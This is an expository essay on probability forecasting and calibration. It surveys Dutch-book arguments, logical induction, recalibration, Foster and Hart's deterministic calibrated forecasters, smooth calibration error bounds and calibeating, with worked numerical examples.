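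Suppose a ticket pays $100 if it rains next Sunday. An agent prices it at $80 today but expects its own price tomorrow to average $85. A bookmaker buys the ticket from the agent for $80. She also sells the agent, for $85, a promise to pay whatever price the agent sets tomorrow. The next day she sells the ticket back at that price and pays the agent the same amount to keep the promise. She has made $5, whatever the price was and whether or not it rains.

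The martingale property does not make an agent calibrated. An agent that gives every event an 80% chance and expects never to change its mind has the property, whether or not 80% of the events happen. Calibration must therefore be argued for separately.

### A bookmaker who can lose

The usual argument is again about betting. Suppose the agent will buy or sell, for 80 cents, a ticket that pays $1 if an event happens. A bookmaker buys a ticket on each of 100 events. If 90 of them happen, she pays $80, collects $90, and can expect to do as well on the next hundred if nothing changes.

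An ordinary Dutch book is a set of bets that is certain to lose money, like the two tickets that cost $105 and paid $100. Here the bookmaker risks her own money, and she loses $10 if only 70 of the next 100 events happen. The agent considers each of her purchases fair, and by Dawid's theorem it gives probability zero to her average profit staying above 10 cents forever. The argument therefore does not show that the agent is inconsistent. It relies on a further principle, that an agent is at fault if someone can risk a limited sum against it and win without limit.

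A gambler can keep the risk limited by staking a share of what she has. Suppose she starts with $1 and always stakes half her fortune on the next event at the agent's price of 80 cents. If the event happens, her fortune grows by a factor of 1.125. Otherwise it halves. After 90 successes in 100 events she has

$$1.125^{90}\times0.5^{10}\approx \$39,$$

and after 180 in 200 she has about $1,538. If only 80 of the first 100 events had happened, she would have been left with about one cent. By the agent's own probabilities her expected fortune is $1 however long she plays, so it must put the chance that she ever reaches $1,538 at no more than 1 in 1,538.

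The principle is plausible only if it limits which gamblers count, because no agent could be safe from every possible gambler. There will always be some possible gambler who happened to back exactly the events that occurred. Which gamblers are fair opponents depends on what the agent could reasonably have been expected to notice, and the betting argument doesn't settle that.

### A market in mathematical claims

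*Logical Induction* (2016) settles it by limiting how much the gamblers can compute. The theory concerns agents that are uncertain about mathematics. A coherent agent can't be, because the probability axioms require certainty about every logical truth. But a person can reasonably assign a 10% probability to some very distant digit of π being a 7, and can become surer by calculating, without observing anything new.

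The agent in this theory sets a price each day for every sentence in a logical language. A share in a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true, so a price of 75 cents means a probability of 75%. A slow but reliable process, such as a community of mathematicians submitting computer-checked proofs, adds to a list of theorems. Traders see all prices up to and including today's, and place orders to buy and sell shares.

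Each trader must compute its strategy for day $n$ in time polynomial in $n$. Its orders must also vary continuously with the prices, so it may buy more shares as a price falls from 81 cents to 79, but it may not switch abruptly from selling to buying at 80.

A trader exploits the market if its possible losses stay within a fixed limit while its possible gains do not. More exactly, the values its holdings could have on each day, consistent with the theorems proved by then, must have a lower bound but no upper bound across all days. Suppose the market always prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents, and a trader buys one share a day. If the proof appears on day $t$, the trader has risked at most 50 cents for each day until then. Each later share is certain to gain 50 cents, so the trader's profit grows without limit.

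A logical inductor is a market that no trader of this kind exploits. The central theorem is that for every such process of deduction, a computer program can calculate the prices of a logical inductor. This is possible because the traders' orders vary continuously with prices. If a trader would buy at one price and sell at another, it does neither at some price in between, so the program can look for prices at which the traders' orders balance. Oakes's proof that every prior fails relied on a discontinuous function, which no trader here can use.

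The guarantee covers only errors that a fast enough method could find, because traders have limited computing time. A trader with sufficiently more time than the market could work out the truth of each sentence before trading on it, and would beat any market that a program could run.

Under this definition, coherence and calibration both follow from the requirement that no trader can exploit the market. Suppose two sentences cost 20 and 30 cents a share, and the process has proved that at least one of them is true. Ten shares of each cost $5 in total and are worth at least $10. If the market kept offering such prices, a trader would exploit it, and for reasons like this the prices of a logical inductor obey the probability axioms in the limit. Now suppose 90% of the sentences priced near 80 cents turn out to be true. A trader that buys small amounts of them, within a budget, would also profit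 without limit. The market therefore has to correct these prices, even if the trader has no theory of why they are too low.

### What the theorems promise

The exact guarantees are weaker than this sketch suggests. They concern a list of sentences that a program can write out efficiently, each of which the theory can either prove or refute. Let $f_i$ be the market's price for the $i$-th sentence on day $i$, and let $a_i$ be 1 if the sentence is true and 0 if it is false. A critic gives each sentence a weight $w_i$ between 0 and 1. The weights must add up to infinity, and an efficient method must calculate them as continuous functions of the prices so far. The weighted gap is

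$$G_n=\frac{\sum_{i\le n}w_i\,(f_i-a_i)}{\sum_{i\le n}w_i}.$$

The calibration theorem uses weights that pick out prices between two rational numbers $u$ and $v$. A sentence has weight 0 if its price lies outside this interval and weight 1 if it lies well inside. Just inside each end, the weight rises in a straight line from 0 to 1 over a short distance, which may change from day to day. The theorem says:

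*Suppose these weights add up to infinity. If the weighted frequency of truth, $\sum w_i a_i/\sum w_i$, converges, its limit lies between $u$ and $v$ inclusive. If it does not converge, it has a limit point between $u$ and $v$ inclusive.*

A limit point is a value that a sequence comes arbitrarily close to infinitely often, though it may also wander far away infinitely often. The unbiasedness theorem extends the result from price intervals to everything a critic may use:

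*For every permitted weighting, zero is a limit point of $G_n$. If $G_n$ converges, it converges to zero.*

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement, *New paper* (2016), mentions only the case in which the frequency of truth converges. The case in which it does not converge also matters. *Logical Induction* describes a list of sentences that come in clusters of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. All the sentences in a cluster say that the same digit of π is even, and the digits lie so far out that nobody can calculate them in time. A sensible agent gives each sentence a probability of 50%.

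If the tenth cluster is true, a billion sentences in a row are true. They make up 90% of all the sentences so far, so the frequency of truth is at least 90% and the gap is about −0.4 or worse. If the eleventh cluster is false, the frequency falls to 10% or less. The gap passes through zero on the way, which is all that the theorem guarantees. On most days the agent looks badly miscalibrated, although no efficient method could have given better forecasts.

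The cause is slow feedback, as with the person who named a hundred medians without hearing any answers. *Logical Induction* has a third theorem for tests that allow enough time for feedback:

*Let $d$ be a strictly increasing function with $d(n)>n$, such that a program can calculate $d(n)$ in time polynomial in $d(n)$. Suppose a permitted weighting gives weight only to sentences numbered $d(1), d(2), d(3)$ and so on, and a program can determine the truth of sentence $d(n)$ in time at most proportional to $d(n+1)$. Then $G_n$ tends to zero.*

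Someone with a fast enough computer could learn whether each tested sentence is true before the market prices the next one. Such a test would have to skip almost every sentence in the clusters, because after testing one it must wait until the relevant digit could have been computed.

Unlike any guarantee a prior gave us in the last section, these theorems hold for every list of sentences of the stated kind, not just almost surely under someone's distribution. They also don't require the agent to have a hypothesis that explains the pattern. If the frequency of truth is always 10%, and no permitted weighting can pick out sentences that are true more or less often than the rest, the market's prices converge to 10%. But none of the theorems limits how long this may take, and *Logical Induction* acknowledges that it can take a very long time. A market may therefore satisfy all of them and still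 be badly calibrated for any period that matters to its users.

Calibration at each price can also be misleading. Suppose 70 of an agent's 100 forecasts at 80% came true. The agent could appear calibrated by also announcing 80% for 50 claims it knows to be true, bringing the total to 120 out of 150, or exactly 80%. Dawid had noted that a forecaster might cheat this way to a limited extent, but that the forecasts would not be calibrated under every selection rule. *Logical Induction* makes the same criticism of its calibration theorem and addresses it with the unbiasedness theorem. A trader that can recognize the 50 easy claims will buy them at 80 cents until the market stops underpricing them.

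### Is recalibration coherent?

When Dawid called the recalibration of sequential forecasts incoherent, he was referring to a proposal he attributed to Morris and Harrison. It treats all the events to which a forecaster first wants to give the same probability, say 80%, as exchangeable, meaning that their order makes no difference to their probabilities. Under this proposal, if 90% of a long run of these events have happened, the forecaster should give the next one a probability near 90%.

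Revising an 80% forecast to 90% because of the forecaster's record gives one event two probabilities, although it looks like ordinary learning from experience. The revision is defensible if the forecaster wrote down all the forecasts in advance, because the 80% then came before the evidence and the 90% after it. But a sequential forecaster already knew the record when arriving at 80%, so if the record was a reason to say 90%, the first forecast should have taken it into account. Moreover, under the forecaster's prior, the events assigned 80% are independent, as in Pratt's coin tosses, so the earlier ones carry no information about the next.

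Other people can make the same correction without being incoherent, just as they can correct for a thermometer that is known to read high. Dawid notes that if events that a forecaster gives a 30% chance happen 20% of the time, someone who uses the forecasts may do best to read "30%" as 20%.

A bookmaker can make an incoherent forecaster lose a calculable amount of money. Suppose an agent's prior makes the events independent with an 80% chance each, but the agent plans to say 90% for event 101 if exactly 90 of the first 100 happen. A bookmaker who knows this makes two trades at the start. She pays the agent $80 for a ticket that pays $100 if event 101 happens, with the trade cancelled unless exactly 90 of the first 100 happen. She also sells the agent a ticket that pays $10 if exactly 90 happen. The agent gives that a probability of about 0.0034, so it pays 3.4 cents. If exactly 90 happen,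 she sells the first ticket back for $90, and her $10 profit covers the $10 she owes on the second. Otherwise, the first trade is cancelled and she owes nothing. Either way, she keeps the 3.4 cents.

The bookmaker can arrange this only if she knows in advance how the agent will depart from its prior, so she cannot exploit an unplanned change. An agent that has planned the change can instead adopt a prior that includes it. "Say 80% for the first 100 events, then say 90% if exactly 90 of them happened and 80% otherwise" is a forecasting system, and every forecasting system corresponds to a coherent prior. An agent with this prior would have asked $90 for the conditional ticket from the start, leaving the bookmaker no gain. Dawid's argument therefore counts against abandoning one's prior, but it is compatible with a prior under which a bad record changes later forecasts.

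Dawid had a second objection, which applies even to people who don't mind being incoherent. A recalibrated forecaster may have a perfect calibration chart and still fail other tests. Suppose that, among the events given a probability of 80%, every odd-numbered one happens and 80% of the even-numbered ones do. The overall frequency is 90%, so the forecaster switches to 90%. The new forecast is 10 percentage points too low for the odd-numbered events and 10 points too high for the even-numbered ones, for which the original forecast was correct.

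Recalibration also changes which forecasts count in a calibration test. Lu points out that feedback and updates to a model can shift its forecasts so that it uses some probabilities only finitely often. If an agent permanently switches from forecasting 80% to forecasting 90%, its old failures at 80% don't affect whether it is calibrated in the limit, however much they harmed the people who relied on them.

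### Checking a model and replacing it

Dawid proposed that a bad record should discredit a prior. He compared this proposal with the statistician George Box's 1980 description of science as the construction of successive Bayesian models. In Box's account, scientists conditionalize within each model as long as it passes empirical tests and replace it when it no longer seems to describe the world.

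In our agent's case, if the events are independent and each has an 80% chance, the probability that 90 or more of the first 100 happen is about 0.0057, or 1 in 175. A scientist using this method who had decided beforehand to reject the model if the result had a probability below 1 in 100 would now reject it. The scientist could then choose any replacement, including one nobody had thought of when the model was built. In this respect the method resembles Putnam's picture of scientists who keep proposing new theories.

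Dawid acknowledged that there are no clear rules for using this flexibility. A scientist who runs 100 tests of a good model, each with a 1% chance of failure, should expect one to fail.

Statisticians who use Bayesian methods now often check their models without treating the checks as part of Bayesian inference. *Approximate posterior recalibration* (2026) makes this division explicit. Bayesian inferences are automatically calibrated on average over data generated from the prior and the model, so miscalibration is a concern only if the prior or model is wrong or the computation is faulty. Recalibration therefore has no role in formal Bayesian inference, but in practice it can help test approximate computations and can be a goal in its own right.

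*Approximate posterior recalibration* also warns that some natural checks would fail an agent that has made no mistake. For example, an agent might forecast $(s+8)/(n+10)$ after $s$ successes in $n$ events. Its forecast starts at 80% and reaches 89.1% after 90 successes in 100. To check it, we might simulate many new records of 100 events using its current beliefs and let a fresh copy of the agent learn from each one. The copies' forecasts would average only 88.3%, because each copy starts again from 80% and the prior pulls its forecast down. The agent needs no correction, since a sensible prior draws estimates towards itself. The paper compares this to the fact that a Bayesian estimate can't be unbiased in the classical sense.

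### What a coherent agent can learn

Radical probabilism permits everything that conditionalization permits, and more. Both permit the agent that says 80% forever, so it is hard to see how radical probabilism could guarantee calibration if conditionalization doesn't. Defenders of radical probabilism have conceded that dropping the classical restrictions does not produce calibration, and they add it as an extra condition. In logical induction, that condition is that no efficient trader may exploit the market. But a Bayesian could also add conditions, by accepting only some priors, so we need to ask what a coherent agent can learn about its own errors.

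Consider an agent that gives 99% of its prior to a model in which each event has an 80% chance, and 1% to a corrected model in which each has a 90% chance. After $s$ successes in $n$ events, the odds in favor of the corrected model are

$$\frac{1}{99}\left(\frac{0.9}{0.8}\right)^{s}\left(\frac{0.1}{0.2}\right)^{n-s}.$$

After 90 successes in 100, the odds are about 0.40 to 1, so the corrected model has a probability of 28% and the forecast is 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.28, or about 83%. After 180 successes in 200, the odds are 15.5 to 1 and the forecast is about 89%. The table compares this agent with one that has only the 80% model and with one that forecasts $(s+8)/(n+10)$. The last agent's prior is spread over every possible frequency, with an average of 80%.

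| Record | Only the 80% model | 99% on 80%, 1% on 90% | Spread over all frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| No events yet | 80% | 80.1% | 80% |
| 45 of 50 | 80% | 80.6% | 88.3% |
| 90 of 100 | 80% | 82.8% | 89.1% |
| 180 of 200 | 80% | 89.4% | 89.5% |
| 70 of 100 | 80% | 80.0% | 70.9% |

The claim that Bayesians cannot learn to be calibrated is therefore false if it means all Bayesians. The agent with two models starts out almost sure of the wrong one and corrects itself by conditionalization alone. If the frequency stays at 90%, its forecasts fall short by about 13 events over its whole future. Its overall gap is about −0.013 after a thousand events and tends to zero.

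The formula multiplies the odds for the corrected model by 1.125 after each success and by 0.5 after each failure, the same factors that applied to the gambler's fortune. Over the same 100 events, her $1 became $39 and the odds rose by a factor of 39. Giving a correction 1% of the prior is like letting her into the market with $1 against $99 backing the original model. If an agent's prior leaves the correction out, she has no money to bet, and no amount of evidence can raise the correction's probability above zero.

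The agent with two models can learn only the correction that its prior contains. After 70 successes in 100 it still assigns 80%, because the only alternative in its prior fits the data worse. If the frequency is 95%, it settles at 90% and remains five points too low. An agent with a prior spread over all frequencies does better in both cases. It can adjust without a hypothesis about causes, since "these events happen 70% of the time" doesn't explain why they happen. But every hypothesis in that prior is a constant frequency, so this agent, like the counting agent, can't learn a pattern in the order of events.

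A coherent agent can learn that one of its models is miscalibrated, but it can't give any credence to the idea that its final forecasts will always be miscalibrated. Each model in the examples specifies a fixed number and doesn't refer to the agent's own forecasts. Suppose a prior also gave some weight to the hypothesis that the true chance always differs from the agent's own forecast by ten points. The merging theorem implies that, if this hypothesis were true, the forecasts would almost surely become arbitrarily close to the true chances. That contradicts the ten-point gap, so the weight must be zero.

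A trader in a logical inductor can act on something close to this idea. The instruction "buy when the price is near 80 cents" applies to the market's own price, whatever reasoning produced it, and the trader keeps applying it after the other traders have placed their orders. For daily events such as rain, a program could set forecasts in the same way, by balancing the orders of traders who bet against its past errors. As long as it used only past outcomes, its forecasts would still match those of some coherent prior. An agent that forecast this way would have reached that prior by first choosing which errors it must not keep making, without deciding which hypotheses about the weather deserve belief.

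## Which tests of calibration a prior can pass on every sequence

The proofs that every prior fails on some sequence combine weather that contradicts each exact forecast with a test that treats 49.95% and 50% as entirely different forecasts. Randomizing the forecasts prevents this contradiction, and a smooth test ignores such a small difference. Either change allows some forecasters to be calibrated on every sequence of weather, but only the smooth test helps an agent with a prior.

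### Forecasting with a random draw

In 1998 Foster and Vohra proved that a forecaster who randomizes can be calibrated whatever the weather. Each day the forecaster assigns probabilities to several possible forecasts and draws one of them accordingly. The weather may depend on the forecaster's method, the past weather and the past forecasts, and therefore on the odds of today's draw, but it may not depend on the result of that draw. Otherwise it could rain exactly when the forecast is below 50%.

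Their later review proves a version of the theorem by treating forecasting as a game between the forecaster and Nature over a fixed number of days. The forecaster may announce only 0, 1/k, 2/k and so on up to 1, and a plan assigns one of these numbers to every possible record. With three days and the forecasts 0%, 50% and 100%, there are seven possible records and therefore $3^7=2{,}187$ plans. Nature chooses among the eight possible sequences to maximize the calibration score, which the forecaster tries to minimize.

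Suppose Nature had to reveal the probabilities with which it will choose each sequence. The forecaster could calculate the chance of rain given the record so far and announce the nearest permitted number. Over a long enough period, these forecasts would be well calibrated, apart from a small rounding error. By John von Neumann's minimax theorem, a player in such a game who may randomize gains nothing from learning the other's probabilities first. Some random mixture of forecasting plans must therefore do equally well without knowledge of Nature's probabilities.

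The minimax theorem shows that the mixture exists but does not describe it. Foster and Hart (2021), in *Forecast-Hedging and Calibration*, give an explicit procedure that is simple enough to run by hand. Suppose the forecaster uses five forecasts and has this record after 65 days, where the gap is again the forecast minus the frequency of rain:

| Forecast | Days used | Wet days | Frequency of rain | Gap |
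|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 | 1 | 10% | −0.10 |
| 25% | 20 | 8 | 40% | −0.15 |
| 50% | 20 | 9 | 45% | +0.05 |
| 75% | 10 | 7 | 70% | +0.05 |
| 100% | 5 | 4 | 80% | +0.20 |

If one of the forecasts has a gap of zero, the forecaster announces it. Otherwise the forecaster finds two neighbouring forecasts between which the gap changes from negative to positive. Such a pair always exists, because 0% can never be too high and 100% can never be too low. Here the pair is 25% and 50%. The forecaster picks one of them at random, with probabilities inversely proportional to the sizes of their gaps, so 25% has probability 0.05/0.20 = 1/4 and 50% has probability 3/4.

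If it rains, a draw of 25% makes an existing shortfall worse, while a draw of 50% reduces an existing excess. To compare these effects, multiply each forecast's past gap by its new error and average over the draw:

$$\text{rain: }\ \tfrac14(-0.15)(0.25-1)+\tfrac34(0.05)(0.50-1)\approx 0.009,$$
$$\text{dry: }\ \tfrac14(-0.15)(0.25-0)+\tfrac34(0.05)(0.50-0)\approx 0.009.$$

A positive result means that the record tends to get worse. The two results are equal, so the expected change in the record is the same whether or not it rains. They are above zero only because the two forecasts are 25 points apart, and smaller steps between forecasts reduce them. Foster and Hart prove that with steps of $1/N$, the expected size of the gap, averaged over all days, is at most $1/(2N)$ in the limit. That is 12.5 percentage points with these five forecasts and half a point with steps of 1%. No method restricted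 to the same list can guarantee less, since the chance of rain might be $1/(2N)$ every day.

Randomized forecasts can also pass much more demanding tests. Foster and Vohra report a theorem of Sandroni, Smorodinsky and Vohra about tests that combine selection rules based on past weather with ranges of forecasts. For any countable list of these rules, some randomized forecasting scheme passes all the tests on every sequence. The list can include every rule that a computer program could carry out.

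None of this gives us a calibrated prior, because an agent with a prior has only one probability of rain after each record. The agent in the table cannot believe both 25% and 50%. If the forecaster makes all the random draws before day 1, each possible set of draws fixes an ordinary forecasting system, which corresponds to a prior and fails the high-low test on some sequence. Nearly all of these systems do well on any given sequence, but none does well on all sequences.

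### What a smooth test ignores

A smooth test weights each day by a function of the forecast that changes only gradually. Ji and Gu (2026), in *A Matching Lower Bound for Online Smooth Calibration*, study the standard measure, the smooth calibration error. For forecasts $f_k$ and outcomes $a_k$ over $T$ days, it is

$$\sup_{w}\ \sum_{k=1}^{T} w(f_k)\,(f_k-a_k),$$

where $w$ ranges over functions from $[0,1]$ to $[-1,1]$ whose values at two forecasts never differ by more than the forecasts do. To look for errors near 30%, a critic can choose a $w$ that peaks there and falls off on both sides. But no permitted $w$ can be large at 49.95% and zero at 50%.

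The two measures differ greatly for the counting agent on the alternating weather that contradicts all its forecasts. In the first 1,000 days, it forecasts exactly a 50% chance of rain on the 500 dry days. On the 500 wet days it forecasts slightly less than 50%, and never the same number twice. If we group identical forecasts and add up the sizes of the groups' total errors, we get about 500. The smooth calibration error is less than 2.4, because the errors on neighbouring days nearly cancel under any gradual weighting.

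The counting agent fails smooth tests on other sequences. Suppose dry and wet spells alternate, each as long as the whole record before it. The frequency of rain then swings between about 1/3 and 2/3, and the agent's forecasts lag. Its average forecast over all days is about 0.15 below the frequency of rain at the end of each long wet spell, and about 0.15 above it at the end of each long dry spell. A critic can detect this gap by giving every day the same weight.

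### A fixed point in place of the draw

Some deterministic forecasters pass smooth tests on every sequence. To see how, suppose the forecaster may also announce numbers between those listed in the table. A forecast of 43.75% lies three quarters of the way from 25% to 50%, so we count one quarter of it in the 25% group and three quarters in the 50% group.

Let $w_i(c)$ be the share of a forecast $c$ that belongs to group $i$, and let $G_i$ be the group's total gap so far, meaning the sum of its errors. The 25% group has a total of 20 × (−0.15) = −3, and the 50% group has a total of +1. The function

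$$\Phi(c)=\sum_i w_i(c)\,G_i$$

then measures past errors near $c$. It rises in a straight line from −3 at 25% to +1 at 50% and crosses zero at 43.75%. The deterministic forecaster announces 43.75%, which is also the average of the random forecast in the previous procedure.

If the outcome is $a$, each total $G_i$ changes by $w_i(c)(c-a)$, and therefore

$$\sum_i G_i^2\ \text{ changes by }\ 2\,\Phi(c)\,(c-a)+\sum_i w_i(c)^2(c-a)^2 .$$

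The term containing $\Phi(c)$ is zero whether or not it rains, and the last term is at most 1. In the example, the sum of squares for the two groups rises from 10 to about 10.20 if it rains and 10.12 if it does not. An agent that starts with empty groups and always forecasts this way has a sum of squares of at most $t$ after $t$ days, so no group's total gap can exceed $\sqrt t$. After 10,000 days, that limit is 100, or 0.01 per day.

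A suitable forecast always exists. If $\Phi(0)\ge0$, the forecaster announces 0%, and the term containing $\Phi$ cannot be positive because the error $0-a$ is never positive. If $\Phi(1)\le0$, the forecaster can announce 100%, and the term again cannot be positive because the error $1-a$ is never negative. Otherwise $\Phi$ is negative at 0 and positive at 1, so by continuity it is zero somewhere in between, and announcing that probability makes the term zero.

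We can also describe the chosen forecast as a fixed point, meaning one that a certain adjustment leaves unchanged. The adjustment lowers a forecast if past forecasts near it were too high and raises it if they were too low, keeping it in the range from 0 to 1. Oakes needed a function with no fixed point, so it had to be discontinuous. When there are more than two possible outcomes, Foster and Hart use Brouwer's theorem that every continuous map from a suitable region to itself has a fixed point.

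They extend the argument to infinitely many groups and prove that one deterministic forecaster satisfies

$$\frac1t\sum_{k=1}^{t} w(f_k)(f_k-a_k)\to 0$$

for every continuous $w$ and every sequence. They call this continuous calibration. Sham Kakade and Foster had obtained a similar result in 2004 with a longer proof. Vladimir Vovk, Akimichi Takemura and Glenn Shafer reached the same idea through betting, in what they call defensive forecasting. If a gambler's stake varies continuously with the forecast, there is always a forecast at which the gambler cannot win, whatever the weather. Logical induction relies on the same continuity when it sets prices.

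The guarantee holds even if an adversary sees the forecast before choosing the weather, because each step of the proof works whether or not it rains. A forecaster who randomizes has no such guarantee if the adversary sees the random draw first.

### The prior behind the forecaster

A deterministic forecaster may consult its own past forecasts, but past outcomes already determine those forecasts. *Truthfulness of Calibration Measures* (Haghtalab, Qiao and colleagues, 2024) notes that one can therefore define such a forecaster as a function of past outcomes alone. This makes it a forecasting system, so it corresponds to a coherent prior.

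One repair is necessary. Foster and Hart's forecaster sometimes announces 0% or 100%. If the weather then contradicts it, the prior supplies no further forecasts. We can let the procedure run as before but move its announced forecast for day $k$, where necessary, to at least $1/(k+2)$ from both 0 and 1. These shifts total less than $\ln t$ over $t$ days, for $t$ above 1, so they do not affect any smooth average in the limit. A sharp test might not tolerate them. With this repair, we can derive the following from Foster and Hart's theorem:

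*There is a coherent prior that gives positive probability to every finite record and whose forecasts are continuously calibrated on every sequence.*

Conditionalization alone produces these forecasts. Some priors therefore guarantee calibration on every sequence under smooth tests, though no prior does under sharp ones. An agent that wants the smooth guarantee can keep Bayes' rule, but it has to choose its prior for this purpose.

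The construction can also include tests restricted to odd days, or to days after rain. We keep separate groups for each selection rule and give the rules positive weights that sum to one. If rule $j$ has weight $\alpha_j$, the same calculation limits each of its total gaps to $\sqrt{t/\alpha_j}$. A single prior can thus pass smooth versions of countably many tests on every sequence. But if the list contains every computable rule, no program can calculate the forecasts. Such a program would have a computable spoiling sequence, so "select the wet days of that sequence" would be a computable rule, and on that sequence its forecasts would fail the test for that rule.

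The guarantee is weak for forecasts the agent rarely makes. Continuous calibration divides the total error by the number of all days, whereas the gap defined at the start divides it by the number of selected days. If the agent forecasts about 30% on only ten days in a million, those forecasts can be badly miscalibrated and barely change the average. The bound of $\sqrt t$ forces a group's own gap to shrink to zero only if the number of days in the group grows faster than $\sqrt t$.

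The prior still fails the high-low test on its own spoiling sequence, where it rains exactly when the forecast is below 50%. Forecasts below 45% miss by at least 0.55 on this sequence, so under the smooth guarantee their share of days must tend to zero. Forecasts well above 50% become rare for the same reason. Nearly all forecasts therefore end up close to 50%, but below it when it rains and at or above it when it doesn't.

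Suppose a gambler uses the forecasts to bet $1 at even odds each day, on rain if the forecast is at least 50% and against rain otherwise. On the spoiling sequence the gambler loses $1 every day, although the forecasts pass every smooth test. A gambler who staked an amount proportional to the forecast's distance from 50% would lose less and less per day.

Foster and Hart argue that people lose little by responding gradually to forecasts. When a forecast is close to the threshold where someone would change their decision, both options look about equally good, so they might as well randomize between them. If the first gambler tossed a coin whenever the forecast was near 50%, and Nature could not see the toss, those bets would break even on average. The randomness would then come from the user of the forecast instead of the forecaster. Smooth tests therefore seem fair where decisions can change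 gradually or the weather does not respond to the forecasts, but they are too lenient where people apply a rigid threshold and something in the world can exploit it.

### How fast the errors can shrink

For sharp tests, researchers usually measure error over $T$ days by adding the sizes of the total gaps for each exact forecast. In the table above, this is 1 + 3 + 1 + 0.5 + 1 = 6.5. Foster and Vohra's randomized forecaster keeps the expected error to order $T^{2/3}$. *Efficient Sequential Calibration with $O(T^{2/3-\epsilon})$ Error Bound* (2026) explains one way to get this rate. With $m$ possible forecasts, rounding contributes an error of about $T/m$, and controlling $m$ separate gaps contributes about $\sqrt{mT}$. Both are about $T^{2/3}$ when $m=T^{1/3}$. For a million days, this gives 100 possible forecasts and an error of about 10,000 from each source, ignoring constants.

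This was the best known rate for more than two decades, until Dagan and colleagues (2024), in *Breaking the $T^{2/3}$ Barrier for Sequential Calibration*, lowered the exponent by an unspecified amount. In October 2026 Dai and Fishelson (2026), in *Explicit Asymptotic Bounds for Sequential Calibration Beyond $T^{2/3}$*, gave the first explicit exponent below 2/3, 0.662942288. Over a million days, again ignoring constants, this lowers the error bound from 10,000 to about 9,500. Dagan and colleagues also showed that Nature can force an error of order $T^{0.54389}$, or about 1,800, even if it must fix the whole sequence in advance. The best possible rate for sharp tests therefore remains unknown.

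For smooth tests, the best possible guarantee is known up to a constant factor. Ji and Gu cite a deterministic forecaster whose forecasts, on every sequence, could be made perfectly calibrated by changing them by at most $2\sqrt T+1$ in total, or about 0.002 per day over a million days. This forecaster also corresponds to a prior. In November 2026 Ji and Gu proved that no forecaster can guarantee an error that grows more slowly than $\sqrt T$, because Nature can force an expected smooth calibration error of at least $\tfrac{9}{155}\sqrt T$.

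In the proof, Nature tracks the number of wet days minus the sum of the forecasts. When this total is positive, Nature makes rain slightly more likely than not, and when it is negative, slightly less likely. If the total ever reaches $\sqrt T/3$ in either direction, Nature makes all remaining days wet or all of them dry, whichever keeps the total from moving back toward zero. A forecaster can avoid this only by overstating the chance of rain when it is above one half and understating it when it is below, and a smooth weighting detects this pattern of errors.

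Someone who honestly forecasts 50% for each of $T$ fair coin tosses has a smooth calibration error of order $\sqrt T$ by chance. Mingda Qiao and Letian Zheng showed that a forecaster can keep this error far smaller by adjusting each forecast slightly to offset past errors, so fair coin tosses are not enough to force an error of order $\sqrt T$ on every forecaster.

### Why a forecaster might lie

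Over any finite period, then, a forecaster who knows the true probabilities can improve a calibration score by announcing something else. Haghtalab and colleagues give an example in which time is divided into blocks of three days. A fair coin decides whether the first day is wet or dry, the second day is always dry and the third is always wet. An honest forecaster who knows this gives the chance of rain as 50%, 0% and 100%. After 100 blocks, the number of wet first days will typically differ from 50 by about four or five, which leaves a small gap between the 50% forecast and the observed frequency of rain.

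A dishonest forecaster can have no gap. If the first day is wet, they say 50% again on the second day, though they know it will be dry. If the first day is dry, they say 50% on the third day, though they know it will be wet. The 50% group then includes one wet day and one dry day from every block, so the record is perfectly calibrated. But the Brier score doubles from 1/12 to 1/6, because the forecaster doesn't use what they know.

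A scoring rule is proper if forecasters minimize their expected penalty by announcing what they believe. The Brier score is proper, but calibration scores are not. Seidenfeld made this objection decades earlier in *Calibration, Coherence, and Scoring Rules* (1985), arguing that a short-run calibration score encourages forecasters to rely on predictable frequencies in a large class of events and ignore more relevant evidence about the event at hand. In the example, the dishonest forecaster relies on the 50% frequency over a convenient class of days and ignores the evidence about the particular day, which points to 0% or 100%.

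Haghtalab and colleagues largely fix this problem by testing the forecasts on a random half of the days, because a forecaster who doesn't know which days will count cannot reliably cancel old errors with new ones. Under their measure, the expected error of honest forecasts is within a constant factor of the lowest possible, and some deterministic forecaster still keeps the expected error to order $\sqrt T$ on every sequence.

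Long-run calibration gives some ground for preferring one coherent prior to another. The prior derived above passes smooth tests on every sequence, while the counting agent fails them when ever longer wet and dry spells alternate. We can prove this without assuming anything about the weather. Seidenfeld also objected that long-run calibration gives no such ground, because every coherent forecaster with feedback is almost sure of being calibrated. He is right if each agent judges by its own prior.

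### Passing without knowing anything

Passing these tests gives only limited grounds for trusting a forecaster, because someone with no knowledge of meteorology can pass them. Foster and Hart call their procedure "backcasting" because it chooses each forecast to offset errors in the past record, not to predict the next day.

Other tests have the same problem. Foster and Vohra describe a theorem by Alvaro Sandroni about tests that give a verdict after a fixed number of days. If announcing the true probabilities would pass such a test with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$, whatever those probabilities are, then someone who knows the test but nothing about the weather can do as well on every sequence by randomizing. The proof again uses a minimax argument. A forecaster who knew the true probabilities could pass by announcing them, so some random strategy must do as well without knowing them.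 Keeping the test secret doesn't prevent this, because the forecaster can treat an unknown test as a random mixture of known ones.

A good record on such a test is therefore poor evidence of expertise, although a bad record still counts against a forecaster. Calibration remains useful to people who rely on forecasts. Foster and Hart imagine a traveller who hears the chance of rain in an unfamiliar city. If the local forecasts are calibrated, the traveller can use the same rule as at home for when to carry an umbrella, without first studying what "70%" means there.

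### Gaining calibration without losing knowledge

A forecaster who adopts a calibration procedure and ignores what they know may no longer separate wet days from dry ones, which worsens the refinement part of the Brier score. In *Calibeating*, Foster and Hart ask whether one can remove a forecaster's calibration error and keep the refinement. Their simplest method replaces each forecast with the frequency of rain on earlier days that had the same forecast.

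The earlier forecaster, who says 75% on odd days and 25% on even days in alternating weather, has a Brier score of 0.0625. Someone applying the method has no earlier record for the first two days' forecasts and might say 50%, but from day 3 on, they replace every 75% with 100% and every 25% with 0%. Their Brier score is 0.005 after 100 days and continues to fall.

Foster and Hart prove that this works on every sequence if the original forecaster uses a finite list of probabilities. In the long run, the new Brier score is no higher than the original refinement score, so the improvement is at least the original calibration score. They call this calibeating. The result holds even if the frequencies never converge or the outcomes are chosen to prevent the improvement.

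The method closely resembles the recalibration that Dawid called incoherent. Dawid had no guarantee that recalibration would improve the forecasts, but Foster and Hart provide one for their method. It holds even in the earlier example, where changing 80% to 90% improves the forecasts for odd-numbered events and worsens those for even-numbered ones, but still lowers the overall Brier score from 0.10 to 0.09.

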